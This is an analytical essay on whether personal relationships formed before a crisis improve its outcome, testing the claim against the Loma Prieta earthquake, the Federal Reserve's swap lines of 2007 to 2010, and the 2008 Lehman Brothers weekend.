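# Personal relationships formed before a crisis and their effect on its outcome

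## The claim and how it can be tested

Personal relationships formed before a crisis are the friendships, acquaintances and working contacts that officials, managers or neighbors already have with one another when an emergency begins. People who have run disaster relief, financial rescues or tense negotiations often credit these relationships with the result, and many organizations spend money on building them through joint exercises, exchange postings, conferences and regular calls. Much of the case for doing so rests on what participants said afterwards, which makes the claim hard to check.

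*Social Capital*, a 2005 article for American federal managers in Government Executive, argues that help comes faster when the caller can say "This is Frank, buddy, I need a hand" than when he first has to explain who he is. Frank Jordan was San Francisco's police chief during the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake. Soon afterwards he was surveying broken bridges and highways from an FBI helicopter, while a Navy hospital ship stood ready across the bay and the California Highway Patrol offered its help. Jordan already knew the FBI officials, naval officers and highway police, and had planned with them for an event of this kind. "We could interact very quickly to coordinate efforts," he recalled. The article contrasts his experience with Hurricane Katrina, where local, state and federal officials lacked such relationships.

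The chiefs of the US Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard made a stronger version of the claim in the Department of the Navy's *A Cooperative Strategy for 21st Century Seapower* (2007). They wrote that forces can surge when a crisis demands it, but "trust and cooperation cannot be surged", and nations have to build them over time. Admiral Gary Roughead, one of the three, later repeated the line in remarks reported by the military news service DVIDS, and said it had been his guiding principle during two years of travel around the world. Chia similarly concluded from a qualitative study, in *Engaging communities before an emergency*, that effective emergency management must be based on relationships and networks.

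These statements combine several claims that need different evidence. The strong claim is that ties formed before a crisis improve its outcome, so that fewer people die, fewer banks fail, or a war does not start. The weaker claim is only that such ties shorten the time to first contact or to agreement. The weaker claim can be true where the strong one is false. A call that goes through in one minute instead of sixty does not change the outcome if the parties had a day to spare, and two friends can quickly agree on a bad plan. The reverse is also possible, since long acquaintance might help each side read the other correctly and so lead to a better decision without a quicker one. The naval chiefs made a stronger claim than either of these, since "cannot be surged" implies that nobody can make up for missing ties once the crisis has begun. A single well-documented case of strangers who came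 to trust one another within hours would refute that claim, but not the more modest ones.

The answer matters to people who expect transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some of them expect a crunch period, the months or few years just before it arrives, when governments and AI companies would have to make large decisions quickly. If trust can't be built quickly once a crisis starts, the people who will make those decisions need to get to know one another beforehand. If offices, hotlines and written agreements work as well as personal relationships, the effort should go into setting those up instead.

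### What counts as a tie

Researchers discuss such relationships under the term "social capital". The political scientist Robert Putnam defined it in *Bowling Alone* (1995) as the features of a society's organization, such as networks, norms and trust, that "facilitate coordination and cooperation for mutual benefit".

The verb "facilitate" in that definition could make the claim impossible to test. If social capital is whatever makes cooperation easier, then it helps in a crisis by definition, and no case could count against it. A test therefore has to measure ties by something other than the result. In *Substitute or Complement*, a study of deaths in the 2011 Japanese tsunami, Ye and Aldrich built an index from each neighborhood's cultural centers, nonprofit organizations, and public facilities such as libraries, gyms and gardens. These measure ties only indirectly, since neighbors may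 meet at a library, but its presence does not establish that any two of them know each other. Where a few dozen officials handle a crisis, researchers can ask more directly who knew whom, and since when.

Bonding ties run within a group. The *Social Capital Primer* on Robert D. Putnam's website gives the example of neighbors who informally watch one another's homes. Bridging ties run between groups, such as the tie between two parents of different faiths who know each other through their children's football team. Linking ties connect people with those who have power over them, such as the tie between a tenant and a city housing inspector who greets the tenant by name. In a flood, a bonding tie could bring help from a next-door neighbor with a boat, a bridging tie from a congregation across town with spare beds, and a linking tie from an official who can send a pump.

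Ties also differ in strength. Granovetter (1973), in *The Strength of Weak Ties*, treated strength as a combination of the time two people spend on each other, the emotional intensity of the relationship, how far they confide in each other, and the services each does for the other. A strong tie is a close relationship with frequent contact, such as between friends who keep each other's spare keys. A weak tie is an acquaintance, such as a former colleague who mentions at a yearly lunch that her firm is hiring. Weak ties are useful because they bring people information and ideas they would not otherwise get, according to a Stanford News (2023) article on Granovetter's work.

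In a footnote, Granovetter classed a nodding relationship between people on the same street, or a customer's dealings with a newspaper vendor, as no tie at all. But he added that in some contexts, such as disasters, it might be useful to distinguish these "negligible" ties from having no relationship. An official who met a counterpart once at a conference may have only a negligible tie to them, but that is possibly enough to get a call returned.

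A broker is a person or organization that connects parties who are not otherwise connected. Burt (2004), in *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, described the simplest act of brokerage as making people in two separate groups aware of each other's interests and difficulties. An intermediary between two hostile governments does much the same. So even when the principals in a crisis do not know each other, their earlier relationships with the same third person may affect its outcome.

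### How a prior tie could help

Many studies had found that people who connect separate groups get better pay and faster promotion, but Burt cautioned that the association "cannot be causal", because networks do not act and are only a context for action. Likewise, a claim that a relationship improved the outcome of an emergency is incomplete unless it includes what somebody did differently because of that relationship. Coleman (1988), in *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital*, distinguished three forms of social capital: obligations and expectations, information channels, and social norms.

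The simplest possibility is that knowing an official gets a call answered. Officials in an emergency may get more calls than they can take, and they are quicker to answer callers whose names they recognize. This is the benefit in the "Frank, buddy" example, and it requires only a slight relationship, perhaps just a direct number and having met before. It is also the easiest benefit to replace, since a duty officer assigned to answer the phone might do as well.

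The person who answers must then decide whether to believe the caller, often with no time to check. If he has dealt with the caller for years, he knows how often the caller was right and whether the caller tends to exaggerate. Similarly, Uzzi (1997) found in *Social Structure and Competition in Interfirm Networks* that close ties between firms in ordinary business bring "economies of time". According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, this is partly because such firms share detailed information that helps them plan, and have their own routines for solving problems together.

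Third, a counterpart may accept a promise without paperwork. Coleman's example, which Social Capital Research's *Coleman on social capital* retells, is the wholesale diamond trade in New York. Merchants lend one another bags of stones to examine without a formal contract or insurance, although the borrower could return counterfeits or poorer stones. Close ties in Uzzi's study allowed similar trust on a smaller scale, such as one firm letting another pay later. In a disaster, the equivalent would be a fire chief who sends engines across the county line on a colleague's word and settles the bill afterwards.

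Finally, someone who knows a counterpart can predict how that person will react. The naval chiefs argued that stationing ships abroad familiarizes crews with the "personalities and behavior patterns of regional actors" and so helps them respond in a crisis. Unlike the other mechanisms, prediction needs no trust or goodwill, so it can work between enemies. A good intelligence file or a well-placed broker might supply the same knowledge without personal acquaintance.

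Personal relationships can also do harm in a crisis. An official who takes his friends' calls first leaves strangers waiting, some of whom may need him more, and one who believes an old colleague without checking will also believe the colleague's mistakes. Uzzi found that the benefits of a firm's close ties rise only up to a threshold, beyond which the ties can leave the firm exposed to outside shocks or cut off from information outside its circle.

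### Four questions for each case

Whether any of this happened in a particular crisis, and whether it made a difference, comes down to four questions:

1. Did the tie precede the crisis?
2. Did it shorten a measurable delay?
3. Would the office, a shared interest or an existing procedure have produced the same result?
4. Did the speed improve the outcome?

Testing the claim requires knowing whether a relationship began before the crisis. Strangers can become friends during a crisis, and years later they may not remember which came first. Such contacts belong to an emergent network, one that forms during a crisis without having been planned. They may be valuable, but they are not a reason to build relationships in advance. The best evidence of a prior tie is a dated record, such as a diary, a letter or a meeting's attendance list.

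Researchers can also reconstruct the sequence from interviews, though less reliably. Doerfel, Chewning and Lai did so for New Orleans, as they explained in Communication Currents' *Communicating to Build Strong Inter-Organizational Networks* (2014). They interviewed more than 50 leaders of businesses and other organizations that Katrina had hit, and mapped each one's contacts before the storm, during the evacuation, on the return to the city, and once normal operations had resumed. Organizations with long-standing, familiar partners recovered sooner, even after the researchers accounted for differences in financial resources. This is close to a proper test of the weaker claim, which would measure ties at one date and recovery at a later one, and compare organizations that had many such ties with those that had few. But the method relies on memory, and a director whose museum reopened quickly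 may recall most vividly the partners who helped.

Measuring a delay requires a recorded start and end time, for instance the first alarm and the first call, or the opening of talks and the signature. "We moved fast because we knew each other" includes neither. It also includes no comparison, and speed can only be judged against the time that people without the relationship needed for the same task, preferably in the same crisis. The New Orleans study has such a comparison, but it measures the time a whole organization took to recover, which is much longer than the minutes or hours Jordan had in mind.

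The weakest part of most anecdotes is their evidence of what would have happened without the relationship. A police chief who calls the FBI after an earthquake will probably get an answer because of his office, whoever he is. Two central banks that both stand to lose from a panic have reason to cooperate even if their governors have never met. Procedures can also support cooperation that appears to rest on personal trust, as in the diamond trade. An Independent Institute review of Richman's work on the trade starts from the point that its merchants live far apart and each can know only a few others well. Richman attributes their honesty to private mechanisms that can credibly threaten to punish a large number of merchants for breaking their commitments. If he is right, someone who lends a bag of diamonds relies on the threat of punishment at least as much as on personal trust in the borrower.

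Changes of personnel can help show whether a response depended on personal relationships or on the office. If an official leaves shortly before a crisis and a successor without the same acquaintances gets the same response, it probably depended on the office. If cooperation stalls until someone brings the predecessor back, the relationships appear more important. In an intermediate case, friends wrote the procedure years earlier. A stranger could have followed it on the day of the crisis, so the friendship added nothing then, but the procedure might not have existed without it. The friendship therefore deserves some credit for preparation, but not for the speed of the emergency response.

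The 2011 tsunami is a clear example of a crisis in which minutes mattered, since the first wave arrived some 40 minutes after the earthquake. In that time, Ye and Aldrich write, neighbors, relatives and volunteer firefighters went into homes and hospital rooms and took out people who could not flee alone, some on their backs, others on mopeds or in cars. A rescuer who already knew which house had a bedridden man in it did not have to search. But the statistics compare death rates across neighborhoods and do not time the rescues, so they do not directly test whether speed helped. Speed is less closely tied to the outcome in slower crises, where a rushed agreement can be worse than a late one.

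A case supports the weaker claim if the relationship formed before the crisis, the delay was measurably shorter, and nothing else would have shortened it as much. The stronger claim also needs evidence of a better outcome. Even then, choosing cases because they ended well or badly (selection on the outcome) can mislead, because it hides how common the supposed cause is in all the other cases. Comparing San Francisco in 1989 with New Orleans in 2005 has this problem, and the two disasters also differed in many ways besides personal relationships.

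Jordan's account meets the requirement that the relationships precede the crisis, since he and the federal officials had worked together before the earthquake. But it gives no times and doesn't compare him with a chief who lacked his contacts. The joint planning that introduced him to his counterparts also gave them a plan, which might have been enough without the friendships. The account also gives no evidence that the quick coordination saved lives.

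## Central bank swap lines, 2007 to 2010

The financial crisis of 2007 to 2010 allows a better test than the Loma Prieta earthquake, because central bankers keep transcripts and date their decisions. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States, lent dollars to fourteen other central banks through swap lines, which are agreements by which one central bank lends its currency to another against the borrower's currency. Several of the governors who arranged the lines had known one another for years, and some later said that this had mattered a great deal.

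### How a swap line supplies dollars

Before the crisis, banks outside the United States, especially in Europe, had bought large amounts of dollar assets, including securities backed by American mortgages. They paid for them with short-term dollar loans that they had to keep renewing. When lenders stopped renewing these loans, the banks urgently needed dollars, but their own central banks, such as the European Central Bank (ECB), could create only their own currencies.

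Broz (2014), in *The Politics of Rescuing the World's Financial System*, describes the Fed's first swap with the ECB:

1. The Fed gave the ECB $10 billion and took €6.93 billion in exchange, at the going rate of $1.442 per euro.
2. The ECB lent the dollars to banks in the euro area that were short of them.
3. After 28 days the ECB returned the $10 billion with interest at 4.65 percent a year, or about $36 million, and the Fed returned the euros.

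Because the Fed and the ECB fixed the exchange rate at the start, the Fed would get the same number of dollars back whatever happened to the euro. If a French or German bank failed to repay its loan, the ECB took the loss, so the Fed did not have to judge which European banks were sound. The Fed's only risk was that the ECB itself would fail to return the dollars, leaving the Fed with euros that might have lost value.

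In *This Time Is Different?*, a chapter of her book *Bankers' Trust*, the political scientist Aditi Sahasrabuddhe argues that a foreign currency is poor collateral in a general panic, because a country that cannot repay its dollars has probably also seen its currency collapse. That risk was remote for the ECB but larger for the central banks of Brazil or Iceland, so the Fed's opinion of the people in charge could matter more there.

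### Who received a line

Usually, a foreign central bank asked for a swap line and the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the Fed's main policymaking body, decided whether to grant it. Sahasrabuddhe lists fourteen grants and seven refusals.

| Date of first agreement | Central banks | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| December 2007 | ECB, Switzerland | No further approval needed to draw |
| September 2008 | Australia, Canada, Denmark, Japan, Norway, Sweden, United Kingdom | No further approval needed to draw |
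| October 2008 | New Zealand | No further approval needed to draw |
| October 2008 | Brazil, Mexico, Singapore, South Korea | Up to $30 billion each; approval needed to draw; at most $5 billion per drawing |
| Refused | Chile, Dominican Republic, Iceland, India, Indonesia, Peru, Turkey | |

There may have been more refusals, because Sahasrabuddhe (2019), in *Drawing the line*, included only the requests she could verify independently. The total outstanding under the fourteen lines peaked at $586 billion in December 2008, according to Broz, and the ECB accounted for about 80 percent of the dollars drawn.

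The Federal Reserve (2008) announced a swap line of up to $15 billion for New Zealand on October 28, and the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *RBNZ, Federal Reserve announce USD facility* (2008) gives the same figure. Sahasrabuddhe's book incorrectly puts the line at $25 billion. The Reserve Bank's deputy governor said the bank had no immediate plans to use the money, according to RNZ's *Fed Reserve to lend NZ central bank $US15b* (2008).

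### The case for personal ties

Sahasrabuddhe concludes that the first swap lines grew out of private conversations between governors who trusted one another, and that personal trust also partly explains which countries the Fed accepted later. She interviewed Ben Bernanke of the Fed, Mervyn King of the Bank of England, Jean-Claude Trichet of the ECB and Masaaki Shirakawa of the Bank of Japan, as well as deputies and staff, and compared their accounts with FOMC transcripts.

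Some of these relationships were much older than the crisis. Bernanke and King had shared an office suite at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s and had a reunion lunch soon after Bernanke took over the Fed. King and Trichet had met at Cambridge University decades earlier. Bernanke told Sahasrabuddhe that building cordial relations with foreign policymakers had been an early priority of his chairmanship. Governors also met at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, where a select group could talk freely over a private dinner. Charlie Bean, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told Sahasrabuddhe that things do get done in the end, but that it is hard to set up such lines quickly without personal relationships.

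Although Bernanke and King were old friends, the Bank of England got a swap line only in September 2008. The ECB and the Swiss National Bank had got theirs in December 2007. King had thought that bailing out banks would encourage them to take more risks, and according to Sahasrabuddhe this is why the Bank of England did not join the others in proposing a line. King knew Bernanke just as well in 2007, but by September 2008 the crisis was far worse.

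Sahasrabuddhe also describes the friendship between Donald Kohn, the Fed's vice chair, and Paul Tucker of the Bank of England, who had got to know each other largely in Basel. On a walk to a formal dinner in South Africa they had a long talk about joint action, and Tucker sensed that the Fed was willing. Because they knew each other, Tucker could find out what the Fed thought without making a formal request that it might refuse. A few weeks later several central banks announced new measures together. The announcement's place in the account suggests that it was the one of December 2007. If so, the walk may have helped the banks to act at the same time, but there is little reason to credit it with the swap lines themselves, since Bernanke and Trichet had already discussed the scheme in September and the Bank of England got no line in that round.

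Mexico is Sahasrabuddhe's main example of a swap line that friendship helped secure. Some FOMC members wanted emerging markets to borrow instead from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which attaches conditions to its loans. Mexico had higher inflation than some of the countries the Fed refused, and it already had a smaller standing line under a North American agreement. But its central bank governor, Guillermo Ortiz Martínez, had friends at the Fed, including Nathan Sheets, the head of the Fed's international finance division. Ortiz had approached Sheets about a line during a visit. When Sahasrabuddhe asked why some officials had wanted to spare Mexico the stigma of going to the IMF, a former FOMC official replied, "That's what you get when you go to dinner parties."

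The remark is good evidence that officials believed friendship had helped Mexico. But Mexico also had the advantages of being a neighbor and major trading partner of the United States. In Sahasrabuddhe's chart of US banks' claims abroad, which leaves out the United Kingdom and the euro area, Mexico ranks second to Japan among 19 applicants. In her 2019 article, she describes American banks as not heavily exposed in Mexico, which is hard to reconcile with that chart.

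India had a larger economy than many recipients, and American banks had lent more to it than to Brazil, but the Fed refused it a swap line. Central bankers from other countries told Sahasrabuddhe that the governor of India's central bank, Duvvuri Subbarao, was an outsider. He came from the finance ministry, had no close relationship with Bernanke, and did not belong to the circle that dined together in Basel. He had taken office only in September 2008, a month before the FOMC chose its emerging-market partners, so he had little time to make friends. The committee also had a financial reason. Sheets told it that India would be the next country with a case, but was less integrated into the global financial system than the four it chose. Subbarao reported that the United States had objected because the rupee was not fully convertible.

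India obtained a dollar line from the Bank of Japan in 2008, which Sahasrabuddhe attributes to trust between Subbarao and Shirakawa. Subbarao had only recently taken office, so the two can hardly have known each other long. Shirakawa had also known Subbarao's predecessor, so goodwill between the two banks may have outlasted the change of governor.

Iceland's central bank governor, Davíð Oddsson, a former prime minister, asked the Fed for a swap line several times. By then, several of his counterparts had lost confidence in him. Stefan Ingves, who ran Sweden's central bank, complained that Iceland had signed an agreement on banking reforms in return for a Nordic credit line and then delivered nothing. According to an Icelandic official, King also refused to help because he did not trust Oddsson. Iceland's three largest banks collapsed in October 2008.

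Knowing Oddsson personally may well have influenced his counterparts, but only by making them wary of him. Someone who had never met him but had studied Iceland's banks would also have had good reason to refuse the country a swap line. The Fed's stated reason was that Iceland was too small to matter to the wider system, and in Sahasrabuddhe's chart American banks had less at stake there than in any other country that applied.

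### How far bank exposure predicts the choice

Fed officials had a selfish reason to lend. If foreign banks defaulted or sold their dollar assets in a rush, American banks that had lent to them would suffer. McDowell, whose qualitative study Sahasrabuddhe summarizes in her 2019 article, concluded that the Fed lent abroad to protect US institutions from such losses. Two statistical studies tested this idea by checking whether the Fed favored countries where American banks had more money at stake.

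Aizenman and Pasricha (2009), in *Selective Swap Arrangements and the Global Financial Crisis*, examined 27 emerging markets, four of which received lines. They used a probit regression, a method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. With bank exposure as the only explanatory variable, their estimate was:

P(line) = Φ(−2.962 + 116.9 × s)

Here s is a country's share of US banks' total foreign claims at the end of 2007, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the number in brackets into a probability. The coefficient of 116.9 had a standard error of 50.7, so it was statistically significant but imprecise. Countries without a line had an average share of 0.7 percent, which gives a probability of about 2 percent of receiving one. Recipients had an average share of 3.4 percent, which gives a probability of about 84 percent. India's share was roughly 3 percent,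 which gives a probability of about 70 percent, but the Fed turned India down.

This variable alone gave a pseudo R-squared of 0.64, a rough measure of fit with a maximum of 1. At a cut-off of 50 percent, it correctly identified 22 of the 23 countries without a line but only two of the four recipients. When Aizenman and Pasricha added trade with the United States, openness to foreign capital and a history of default, they predicted every case correctly, but they had complete data for only 21 countries, very few of them recipients. The coefficient on bank exposure also jumped to 3,969, with a reported standard error of zero. This typically happens when the variables separate the cases perfectly, and it leaves no usable estimate of how much each variable mattered.

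Broz included rich countries as well, and counted the euro area as one case. US banks' exposure to a country alone accounted for 59 percent of the variation in which countries received a line. It remained significant when he controlled for factors such as economic size, trade, inflation and foreign currency reserves. In a version limited to countries with data on dollar shortages, the estimated probability of a line rose from 13 percent where US banks had claims of $1 billion to 57 percent where they had $41 billion. But Broz did not know which countries had asked for a line, so his model treats those the Fed refused the same as those that never applied.

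Sahasrabuddhe's chart of applicants allows a crude check of the idea that avoids that problem. If the Fed had accepted every applicant where US banks had more at stake than in Turkey and refused the rest, it would have made the same decision in 16 of the 19 cases shown. The exceptions are India, which would have received a line, and Sweden and New Zealand, which would not. New Zealand's line is also hard to explain by friendship, since Sahasrabuddhe describes no relevant personal tie.

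Neither study measured personal relationships, so their results don't rule out that those relationships mattered. Bank exposure and friendship are also probably correlated, because governors of countries with large international banks are the most likely to be invited to private dinners in Basel. A direct test would use the guest lists of those dinners from before August 2007 to check whether, among applicants with similar bank exposure, those who attended were more likely to receive a swap line. With only about 21 known applicants, the test could detect only a large effect. Sahasrabuddhe limits her own claim in *Bankers' Trust*, writing that trust can sway decisions "on the margins" but cannot secure a line for a country that fails the main economic criteria.

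### Political reasons for the later lines

In her 2019 article, Sahasrabuddhe explained the Fed's choice of emerging markets mainly by politics. She argued that the Fed favored countries that were open to foreign capital, had a growing voice in bodies such as the Group of Twenty (G20), and broadly supported the American-led financial order. She treated personal ties as only one consideration among several, mentioning, for example, that Ortiz shared the Fed's views on policy.

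Her own probit regression covered 154 economies and measured financial openness on a scale from 0 to 1. Openness had a coefficient of 1.93 (standard error 0.58). When she controlled for economic significance and inflation, which reduced the sample to 129, the coefficient was 2.07 (standard error 0.78). The estimated chance of receiving a swap line was about 3 percent for economies that scored below 0.2 and about 20 percent for fully open ones. India scored 0.164 and Brazil 0.653, so openness helps explain why the Fed gave a line to Brazil but not India, which bank exposure does not. Openness does not explain why the Fed also refused Chile, a fully open economy. Sahasrabuddhe attributes that refusal to Chile's small size and its lack of influence in the G20.

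South Korea is the most useful case in the article because the Fed reversed its decision within weeks. The Fed turned down Korea's requests in September 2008. In October, after plans for a G20 summit and Korea's future presidency of the group became known, it asked the Bank of Korea to apply and approved the request almost immediately. Conditions in emerging markets had also worsened, so politics may not fully explain the reversal. But nothing in Sahasrabuddhe's account suggests that Korean officials had formed new personal relationships at the Fed in those weeks.

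The book and the article also rely on some of the same passages in the October 2008 transcript. Richard Fisher, president of the Dallas Fed, praised Mexico's central bank and its governor at that meeting. His praise could reflect friendship, respect for their competence, a wish to stay on good terms with a neighbor, or quite possibly all three. The transcript doesn't show which motive decided his vote.

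### The speed of the lines

Personal ties let the governors reach one another at once in 2007, but opening a swap line took them months. On September 18, Bernanke told the FOMC that he and Trichet had a plan for the Fed and the ECB to auction funds at the same time, with swaps supplying the ECB with dollars. The first lines opened only in December, nearly three months later. Sahasrabuddhe recounts that officials on both sides had been reluctant and that European central bankers at first resisted the idea.

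When both sides wanted a line, they could arrange one in days. King and Roger Ferguson, then the Fed's vice chair, worked one out on September 12 and 13, 2001, after the attacks on New York and Washington. The two men were close, but they also faced an obvious emergency. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, Japan had its line running within a few days, which Shirakawa later credited to "strong mutual trust among central banks." By then the Fed had been operating such lines for nine months, and it opened seven that September with central banks whose governors it presumably knew to very different degrees.

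The last emergency agreement of the period, in May 2010, was also the fastest. The swap lines had expired in February, and that spring Greece's debt crisis again made dollars scarce in Europe. On Sunday, May 9, Bernanke told the FOMC that Trichet had called him the day before with "what I would characterize as a personal appeal" to reopen the lines. King and Shirakawa had personally called that morning with the same request. Trichet had also told Bernanke in strict confidence about major decisions the ECB had just made.

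The transcript is the best evidence for personal ties in this episode because it records what Bernanke said at the time, rather than what he recalled after a success or in answer to a scholar's question about friendship. He evidently expected the committee to care that the request was personal. The transcript also shows that Trichet trusted him with confidential information that could help the committee decide, which is more specific than goodwill.

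However, the timing of the calls limits what they can explain. Luecke had already summoned the committee on May 8 for a meeting at 11:15 the next morning (*Arrangements for a Videoconference on May 9, 2010*, 2010). Trichet's appeal may have prompted the meeting, but King and Shirakawa called after it was scheduled. At 9:15 p.m. on May 9, the Fed announced new lines with the ECB, the Bank of England, the Swiss National Bank and the Bank of Canada. Bernanke's quoted remarks mention no appeal from the Swiss or the Canadians. Shirakawa had appealed personally, but according to the Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2010), the Bank of Japan would only be "considering similar measures soon."

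"Personal" may also have meant only that one governor had called another instead of leaving the request to their staffs. The transcript is not enough to support Sahasrabuddhe's claim that the lines could not have reopened without the personal connections, because it does not show how Bernanke would have answered a new ECB president who made the same request for the same reasons.

Bernanke and Trichet held the same posts in 2007 and 2010, so their acquaintance alone cannot explain why arranging the swap lines took months the first time and a weekend the second. They may have grown closer over three years of crisis calls, but that closeness would have come from the crisis rather than from earlier preparation. The more obvious difference is that by 2010 the central banks had used the lines for more than two years and could bring back familiar terms.

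Most accounts credit the lines with calming markets, as Broz notes, but the benefit to the emerging markets is less clear. Aizenman and Pasricha found that the four recipients' currencies rose by about 4 percent on average the day after the announcement, while those of other emerging markets barely moved. Most of that average came from South Korea's currency, which rose nearly 11 percent. All four currencies later fell below their earlier levels. The cost of insuring against a government default dropped by similar amounts in countries with and without a line. So even if friendship won Mexico its line, the lasting benefit may have been modest.

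### Bernanke's convictions and the lines of 2020

Bernanke had studied the Great Depression as an academic, and he told Sahasrabuddhe he had learned from it not to let the money supply collapse, to keep credit available, and to be bold in a crisis. Many of the officials she interviewed thought the response would have been different under another chair. Some named Sheila Bair, head of the US agency that insures bank deposits, who worried more that rescues would encourage banks to take risks. They may be right that Bernanke mattered, but their argument is about his beliefs, not his friendships. A chair with the same beliefs and few foreign acquaintances would probably have opened lines with the ECB anyway, while one with Bernanke's friends and King's original views might have waited.

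The Fed also had a precedent, having first set up swap lines in 1962 and used them again in 2001. Even so, Sheets later recalled that his colleagues had to figure things out "from scratch" in 2007 and 2008. In 2009 he proposed making some of the lines permanent, partly because the people who had done that work might have moved on by the next crisis. In 2013 the Fed made permanent its lines with the ECB and the central banks of Canada, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

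The swap lines opened during the pandemic help separate the effect of the person from that of the office, because the governors who had arranged the 2008 lines had left their posts by March 2020. The Fed's new chair, Jerome Powell, was a lawyer who had worked in private equity, and journalists wondered whether he had enough standing with his foreign counterparts. On March 19 the Fed announced temporary lines with the nine central banks that had received one in 2008 but had no permanent line. Sahasrabuddhe accepts in *Bankers' Trust* that Powell's relationships mattered much less, because the permanent lines already existed.

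So the Fed reopened the whole network in 2020 without the friendships that she credits with creating it. Those friendships may still deserve some credit for that if they helped create the lines. They may also have had a lasting effect on who was included, since the Fed returned to the same fourteen partners and again left out India.

Mexico's experience suggests how much one friend at the Fed could help a country seeking a swap line. In 2009, Sheets considered including Mexico along with Canada in his proposal for permanent lines. He had left the Fed by 2013, when the FOMC voted to give a permanent line to Canada but not to Mexico. Sahasrabuddhe links Mexico's exclusion to Sheets's departure, though the committee may have preferred to limit the group to major financial centers. Mexico still received a temporary line in 2020.

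## Treasury, Federal Reserve and FDIC leaders in 2008

The Fed could open a swap line by a vote of its own committee, but rescuing banks at home usually required several agencies. Three officials led the American response to the panic of autumn 2008: Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary; Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chair; and Timothy Geithner, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the part of the Fed that deals most with Wall Street. Sheila Bair, who chaired the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), was not part of this group, but her agency held a legal power that the other three came to need. If close relationships speed agreement, the decisions that left Bair out should have gone more smoothly than those that required her.

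### Ties before August 2007

All four held their posts before the crisis began in August 2007. Geithner had run the New York Fed since late 2003. Bernanke became chair of the Fed in February 2006, Bair took over the FDIC that June, and Paulson left the investment bank Goldman Sachs for the Treasury in July. The oldest tie that can be dated from public records is between Bernanke and Geithner. Bernanke had been a Fed governor until 2005, so the two had served together on the FOMC for more than a year before he returned as chair.

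Bair and Paulson took office within weeks of each other, so she had as much time as he did to get to know Bernanke. Length of acquaintance therefore can't explain why Paulson became an insider and she did not. A likelier reason is that their duties differed, since the FDIC's main concern was protecting depositors and the fund that insured them.

The three men had also handled the collapse of the investment bank Bear Stearns together in March 2008, so some of their closeness grew out of the crisis. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, shows them in constant contact by that autumn. According to the FCIC's chapter on the failure of Lehman Brothers, *September 2008*, Paulson held a call on September 9 with Bernanke, Geithner and Christopher Cox, the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, to prepare for a possible Lehman bankruptcy.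 The chapter does not list Bair among the participants, but Lehman was an investment bank rather than an insured deposit-taking bank, so her absence need not reflect her personal relationships with the others.

### The Lehman weekend

Lehman held real estate that other bankers considered badly overvalued, and it funded much of its business with short-term loans that lenders were withdrawing. On Wednesday, September 10, a New York Fed official circulated a plan to gather the firms with the most to lose and have them work out a rescue. Paulson, Geithner and Cox began meeting with the heads of the big Wall Street banks at 6:45 p.m. on Friday, September 12, according to Chris Wright Media's *Anatomy of a disaster* (2020). Bernanke stayed in Washington in case he had to convene the Fed's board to use its emergency lending powers.

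Paulson told the bankers that the government would put in no money. CNNMoney's *Three days that shook the world* (2008) describes the three plans he and Geithner then gave them to work on: a joint fund to sell Lehman off gradually, financing for the assets that a buyer would not take, and preparations for a bankruptcy. The bankers had until Asian markets opened on Sunday night, New York time.

That meeting took place two days after a staff memo, which also advised officials to decide the most they would lend but hide from the bankers that they would lend anything. A bluff like this works only if nobody gives it away, so trust among the officials could have helped. Rodgin Cohen, a lawyer for Lehman, told the FCIC that he thought the government was playing "a game of chicken" with the banks.

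By Saturday night the pressure seemed to have worked. The British bank Barclays would buy Lehman, and the other banks would finance the assets it did not want. But the New York Fed required Barclays to guarantee Lehman's obligations until the sale closed. British law required a shareholder vote on the guarantee, which would take weeks, unless the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the British regulator, waived the requirement. On Sunday the FSA declined. At about 9:45 a.m. Paulson told Lehman's president, "Deal's off," according to CNNMoney's *A flag on the play*.

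The participants disagree about how much warning New York had:

- Paulson wrote in his memoir, *On the Brink*, that Alistair Darling, the British finance minister, had called him on September 12 with concerns about a Barclays purchase, as City A.M.'s *Darling blamed for Lehman fall* reports.
- Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, recalled in the Taipei Times (2009) that he and John Varley, the chief executive of Barclays, concluded on Saturday that no deal was possible without an American guarantee.
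- Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's general counsel, told the FCIC that Sunday's refusal "stunned" him. He said Barclays had known about the guarantee all along, because JPMorgan had given one when it bought Bear Stearns.
- The FSA told the FCIC that it had first heard of the guarantee on Saturday night.

If Paulson's date is right, he learned of London's doubts two days before the deal collapsed. He and Darling could evidently reach each other, but the call did not persuade the Americans to plan for a refusal. Channel 4's *How Britain could have saved Lehman Brothers* reports that Varley and Sants were in touch "every thirty minutes" that weekend. Some senior British government sources told the Taipei Times they wondered whether Bob Diamond, who was negotiating for Barclays, had played down London's caution. If he did, the frequent contact between the bank and its regulator in London did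 not help the Americans.

American and British officials also disagree about who stopped the sale of Lehman Brothers to Barclays. Paulson blamed Alistair Darling, the British chancellor, while British regulators blamed the lack of an American guarantee. Darling later admitted that he had vetoed the purchase because he would not make British taxpayers liable for an American bank. These accounts are compatible, since either government could have saved the deal by taking on the risk, but both refused.

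A friendship would probably not have changed this. Geithner personally pleaded with Callum McCarthy, the FSA's chairman, to waive the vote, and McCarthy asked the New York Fed to provide the guarantee itself. Each man understood what the other wanted. Bernanke's old friendship with Mervyn King could not settle the matter either, because the decision belonged to Darling and the FSA, not to the Bank of England, which King led.

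A clear refusal on Friday would have given officials in New York more time, but probably not another buyer. Bank of America told Paulson that day that it would not buy Lehman without government support. On Saturday its chief executive met the head of Merrill Lynch, and the bank agreed to buy Merrill instead. The extra time might have made Lehman's bankruptcy more orderly. On Sunday, officials urged Lehman's team to file for bankruptcy that night, but its lawyer objected that only the board could authorize a filing and that the papers would take time to prepare. Lehman filed on Monday, September 15.

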